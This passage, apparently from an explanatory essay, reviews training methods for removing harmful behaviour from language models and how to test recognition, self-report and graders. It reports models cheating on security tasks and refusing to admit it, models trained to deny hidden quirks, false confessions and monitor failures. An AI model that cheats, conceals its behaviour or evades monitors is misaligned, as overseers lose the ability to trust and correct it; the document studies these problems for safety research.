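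Recognition was only assumed. The models did about as well as ordinarily trained ones at predicting the last word of a passage and, after fine-tuning, on a set of language-understanding tasks, but none of these tests asked them to identify toxic text. Such a test would be easy to run, because the markers turn the model into a classifier, much as ELM's expert and novice prefixes do. By Bayes' rule,

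P(bad | x) / P(good | x) = [P(x | bad) / P(x | good)] × [P(bad) / P(good)]

Suppose 5% of sentences carry the "bad" marker and a certain sentence is 20 times as probable after "bad" as after "good". The odds that it is bad are then 20 × 0.05 / 0.95, or about 1.05 to 1, a probability of 51%. A detector like this would probably repeat some of the original classifier's mistakes, because it learned from that classifier's labels.

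### Rewriting and tagging it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used a language model to rewrite much of the unsafe text. Text rated 1 to 3 became educational material that explains the risks or the history. For example, a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. Text rated 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant declines a harmful request and gives a reason, and these dialogues then became articles with moral lessons. Like the stories of aligned AIs that Tice and colleagues added, the rewritten text gives the model being trained examples of good conduct.

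After ordinary safety training, models with 1.7 billion parameters that had been trained on different data mixtures all complied with almost no harmful requests. Differences between them appeared after further fine-tuning on harmless math problems, which often weakens refusal.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Text rated 0 plus rewritten text | 33.6% |
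| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus harmfulness tags | about 8% |

The model trained only on the safest text did worse than the one trained on unfiltered text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that models trained on some 4chan text were easier to detoxify. But the difference is only five points, and the attack rate doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize harmful requests or recognized them and complied anyway. Maini and colleagues also say their additions help a model understand why a request is unsafe, but they did not test this separately.

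The tags come closest to a measure of recognition. A tag is a marker that the developers insert at random points in unsafe passages, making up about 5% of the text, and never in safe ones. While the model writes, a search procedure checks how likely the tag is to come next after each candidate continuation and discards the half of the candidates where it is most likely. This can help only if the tag becomes more likely in unsafe text. The forum company could measure the same probability on users' posts and count hits and false alarms, but Maini and colleagues report no such figures. Timing also seems to matter, since attacks succeeded about 30% of the time when the tags appeared only during fine-tuning.

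### Putting the behavior in a detachable part

Security vectors address a different situation, in which a developer has to fine-tune a well-behaved model on data that contains harmful examples. The forum company would face this if it fine-tuned its model on old forum threads. In the method of Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, the developer first freezes the model and trains a small set of extra weights, the security vectors, until the model gives harmful answers with them attached. The developer then freezes these extra weights, leaves them attached, and fine-tunes the model's own weights on the new data. Each training step changes those weights by

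Δθ = −η ∇L(f(x; θ, s), y)

where θ stands for the model's own weights, s for the security vectors, x for a prompt and y for the answer in the training data. L measures how far the model's output f is from y, ∇L is the gradient of L with respect to θ, and η sets the size of the step. On a harmful example, the security vectors already make the output match y, so the gradient is small and θ barely changes. Harmless examples still change θ as usual. After fine-tuning, the developer removes the security vectors, and with them the harmful behavior.

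Security vectors trained on 100 harmful examples protected Llama-2-7B-Chat when it was fine-tuned on 1,000 others. After ordinary fine-tuning on those 1,000 examples, 55% of the model's answers to harmful requests got the worst possible harmfulness score, compared with none when the security vectors were attached during training. When the harmful examples were mixed with facts about 100 invented people, the protected model learned all the facts and still gave no answers with the worst score. The published version of the paper (2024) also applies the method to hallucination.

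Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the model could still recognize harmful text. It probably could, because the harmful examples hardly changed its weights. But for the same reason, the model would learn little from those examples about how to detect harmful text better. Conditional training has the advantage here because it lets the model learn from everything it reads.

### Confessing separately from the task

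A model also needs to recognize its own misbehavior and be willing to report it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models UK AISI tested cheated on computer-security tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked.

In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a confession after each answer. The training rewards honest confessions separately from the task, so a model doesn't lose task reward by admitting a failure. The confessions measure a form of recognition. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a low rate of missed misbehavior, but that rate means little without the rate of false confessions.

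Dietz and colleagues report both rates for their method, which trains an "honest persona" in a small set of extra weights called an adapter. The adapter is off while the model answers and then switches on to review the answer, so training it can't change how the model normally behaves. They tested the method on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to favor invented quirks, such as mentioning a country's population when it is irrelevant, and to deny doing so.

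| Reviewer of the model's answers | Quirky answers flagged | Clean answers flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| The quirky model itself | 0% | 0% | – |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| The quirky model with the adapter on | 96.6% | 4.7% | 3.5 |

The adapter made the model better at distinguishing quirky answers from clean ones, as well as more likely to flag answers. If the ordinary model's threshold were lowered until it also flagged 4.7% of clean answers, it would catch only about 64% of the quirky ones. The quirks were fictional, so an outside reviewer couldn't have known about them, and the adapter's training data contained no examples of them. Even so, the reviews the model wrote with the adapter often named the exact quirk. The model evidently retained information about the quirks, and training it to deny them had only suppressed its reports.

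These results come from the best of several wordings, and Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once. In the version above, the adapter is also active while the model rereads the conversation. Versions that left the internal states from the original answer untouched averaged 85–87% accuracy, compared with 96% for the version above. The test covers only the model's own answers, so it doesn't show whether such a model would flag insults written by other people.

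Ordinary training can make models less likely to admit to a behavior. *AuditBench* (2026) gave versions of Llama-3.3-70B one of 14 hidden behaviors each, then trained them not to admit it, and they confessed less often.

### A before-and-after test

A developer could find out what a particular training method costs by giving the model the same items before and after it. For the forum model, the test might look like this:

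| Ability | Items | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing | Messages that provoke rudeness, and ordinary messages | Insulting replies | Needless refusals |
| Flagging | Insults, and harmless posts that resemble them | Insults not flagged | Harmless posts flagged |
| Explaining | The same posts, with explanations written by people | Explanations that leave out the insult or why it hurts | Insults "found" in harmless posts |
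| Self-report | Conversations in which the assistant was or wasn't insulting | Denied insults | False confessions |

Self-report is the hardest to test, because a successfully trained model has few insults of its own to report. The developer can put insulting replies from the old model into the conversation and ask both versions whether the assistant's last reply was insulting. Both versions then judge the same replies, but the new model did not write them. The developer could partly make up for this by also asking the new model about its general tendencies and comparing its answers with its actual rate of rude replies.

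*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) sorts the answers for scoring into confessions, denials, and a third group for refusals and unclear replies, so a refusal doesn't count as a denial.

A detector that catches every liar can still raise many false alarms. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026), Qwen 72B used a verified record to judge whether a source was lying. It caught every liar but cleared at most 61.7% of the honest sources. Models can also give false confessions about themselves. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely confessed on 17.5–20% of the questions about four traits that nobody had trained into it, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

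The developer should keep the wording of the questions the same, because *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) found that changing a monitor's prompt can reduce misses but increase false alarms. The developer should also train a control copy for the same length of time on unrelated, harmless data. If the control also gets worse at flagging insults, the loss isn't specific to removing the behavior. A control also helps in judging self-reports, because a control model in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) made up a specific, sinister-sounding confession although it had no hidden quirk.

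### How many items the test needs

Suppose the model flags 90% of insults before training and 87% afterwards, with a different set of n insults for each version. The usual test of whether chance could explain the difference is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. With 1,000 independent insults per version, z is 0.03 / 0.0143, or about 2.1. That is just above the conventional cut-off of 1.96, and chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3.5% of the time.

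A thousand insults per version is still a fairly weak test. The measured drop varies from sample to sample, so a true drop of three points would pass the cut-off only about 56% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 1,770 insults per version. The insults must also be independent, because ten near-copies of one insult, or ten answers to the same prompt, provide much less information than ten separate cases.

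Giving both versions the same insults reduces the number needed. Some insults are obvious and others are subtle, so the two versions will tend to miss the same ones. These shared misses say nothing about what changed. Only the insults on which the versions disagree matter, and the test becomes approximately

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number that only the old version caught and c the number that only the new version caught. Say that out of 1,000 insults, b is 50 and c is 20. The hit rate has again fallen by three points, but z is now 30 / √70, or about 3.6. At the same rates of disagreement, about 340 shared insults would give a z of 2.1. If the two versions' misses were unrelated, we would expect b to be 117 and c to be 87, and z would be 2.1 with 1,000 insults, so sharing them would gain nothing.

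The developer also needs to test both versions on the same large set of harmless posts to measure false alarms. If false alarms fell from 10% to about 7.5% while hits fell by three points, d' would be unchanged.

More test items can't make up for having only one training run. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times with the same procedure, rewarding only correct solutions. The resulting models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles but admitted 26% to 90% of their failures. Even changing how the computer grouped its calculations, which should make no mathematical difference, could shift the admission rate greatly. A developer who trained one model could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the method. Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed answers reduced the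 variation, but it also lowered the small models' success at the puzzles.

### Graders with the same blind spots

Developers often use another language model to grade these answers. If the grader comes from the same family and had the same training, it may miss the same insults as the tested model, and the test will then understate the damage.

Language models tend to favor models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models grade other models' written answers to difficult questions without seeing an answer key. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how often they gave the same answers, beyond what their accuracy would predict. Every grader gave higher marks to models more like itself, even after controlling for the graded model's accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the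 answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). The paper also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

Choosing a grader from another family may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim:

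shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' rates of accepting false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The paper reports an average correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, using one kind of probe on the models' internal states. If both models accept 20% of false claims, these correlations give shared error rates of 9.8% and 8.2%. Replacing one model with another from the same family that accepts only 10%, and keeping the correlation at 0.36, would lower the rate to 6.3%. A grader's accuracy can therefore matter more than its family. The measured shared error was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them with this kind of probe, but 8.4% and 8.9% with another kind, so the advantage of using a grader from a different family disappeared.

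A grader that isn't an ordinary language model may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that models built specifically to make decisions shared many errors with language-model graders.

None of these studies tested models before and after training away a behavior, so we don't know how much such training adds to shared errors. It could add a good deal if a developer trains a whole model family on the same examples, because every model in the family might become reluctant to call a post an insult.

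Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that needs no labels, in which each model judges a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But a reluctant moderator would pass, because it would consistently say that a subtle insult is harmless and deny that it is insulting. Catching this error requires posts that people have labeled. The model from before the training is also a useful second grader, because it can't have blind spots caused by that training, though it will still have any it had before.

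### The case for removing the knowledge anyway

Some knowledge may be dangerous enough to remove even if the model gets worse at detecting harmful content. If a model can explain how to make a virus more contagious, a single successful jailbreak could do more harm than thousands of missed detections. Methods that preserve knowledge leave something for an attacker to recover. A conditionally trained model has learned to write toxic text after the "bad" marker, and anyone who obtains a set of security vectors can attach them to the matching model. Once a model's weights are public, people can also fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall it.

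On this view, a separate detector should recognize the behavior. It could be a small classifier, which can label a dangerous request but can't answer it, or a more knowledgeable model that only a few people can use. For example, Maini and colleagues trained one of their classifiers on 9,000 toxic examples, including posts from 4chan, to make it a stronger filter. They rewrote unsafe text for the language model so that it wouldn't learn from the raw abuse.

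A separate detector has its own drawbacks. It has to be tested for false alarms. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B as a rater, it scored an article about motorized sunglasses 4 out of 5 for harm, citing self-harm and radiation. A detector also checks only what passes through it, so one that screens users' requests won't help an AI agent recognize a security flaw in a program it is repairing. And removal may not make a model safe enough to justify these drawbacks, since orthogonal boundary unlearning, which tries to spare harmless expertise, left most of the hazardous knowledge in place.

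The case for removal is therefore strongest for specialist facts that few users need. It is much weaker for insults, manipulation and deception, which are hard to recognize without the understanding that removal would take away. A moderator that can't recognize insults is useless to the forum company, and suppression carries little risk there because tricking the moderator into writing an insult would do little harm.
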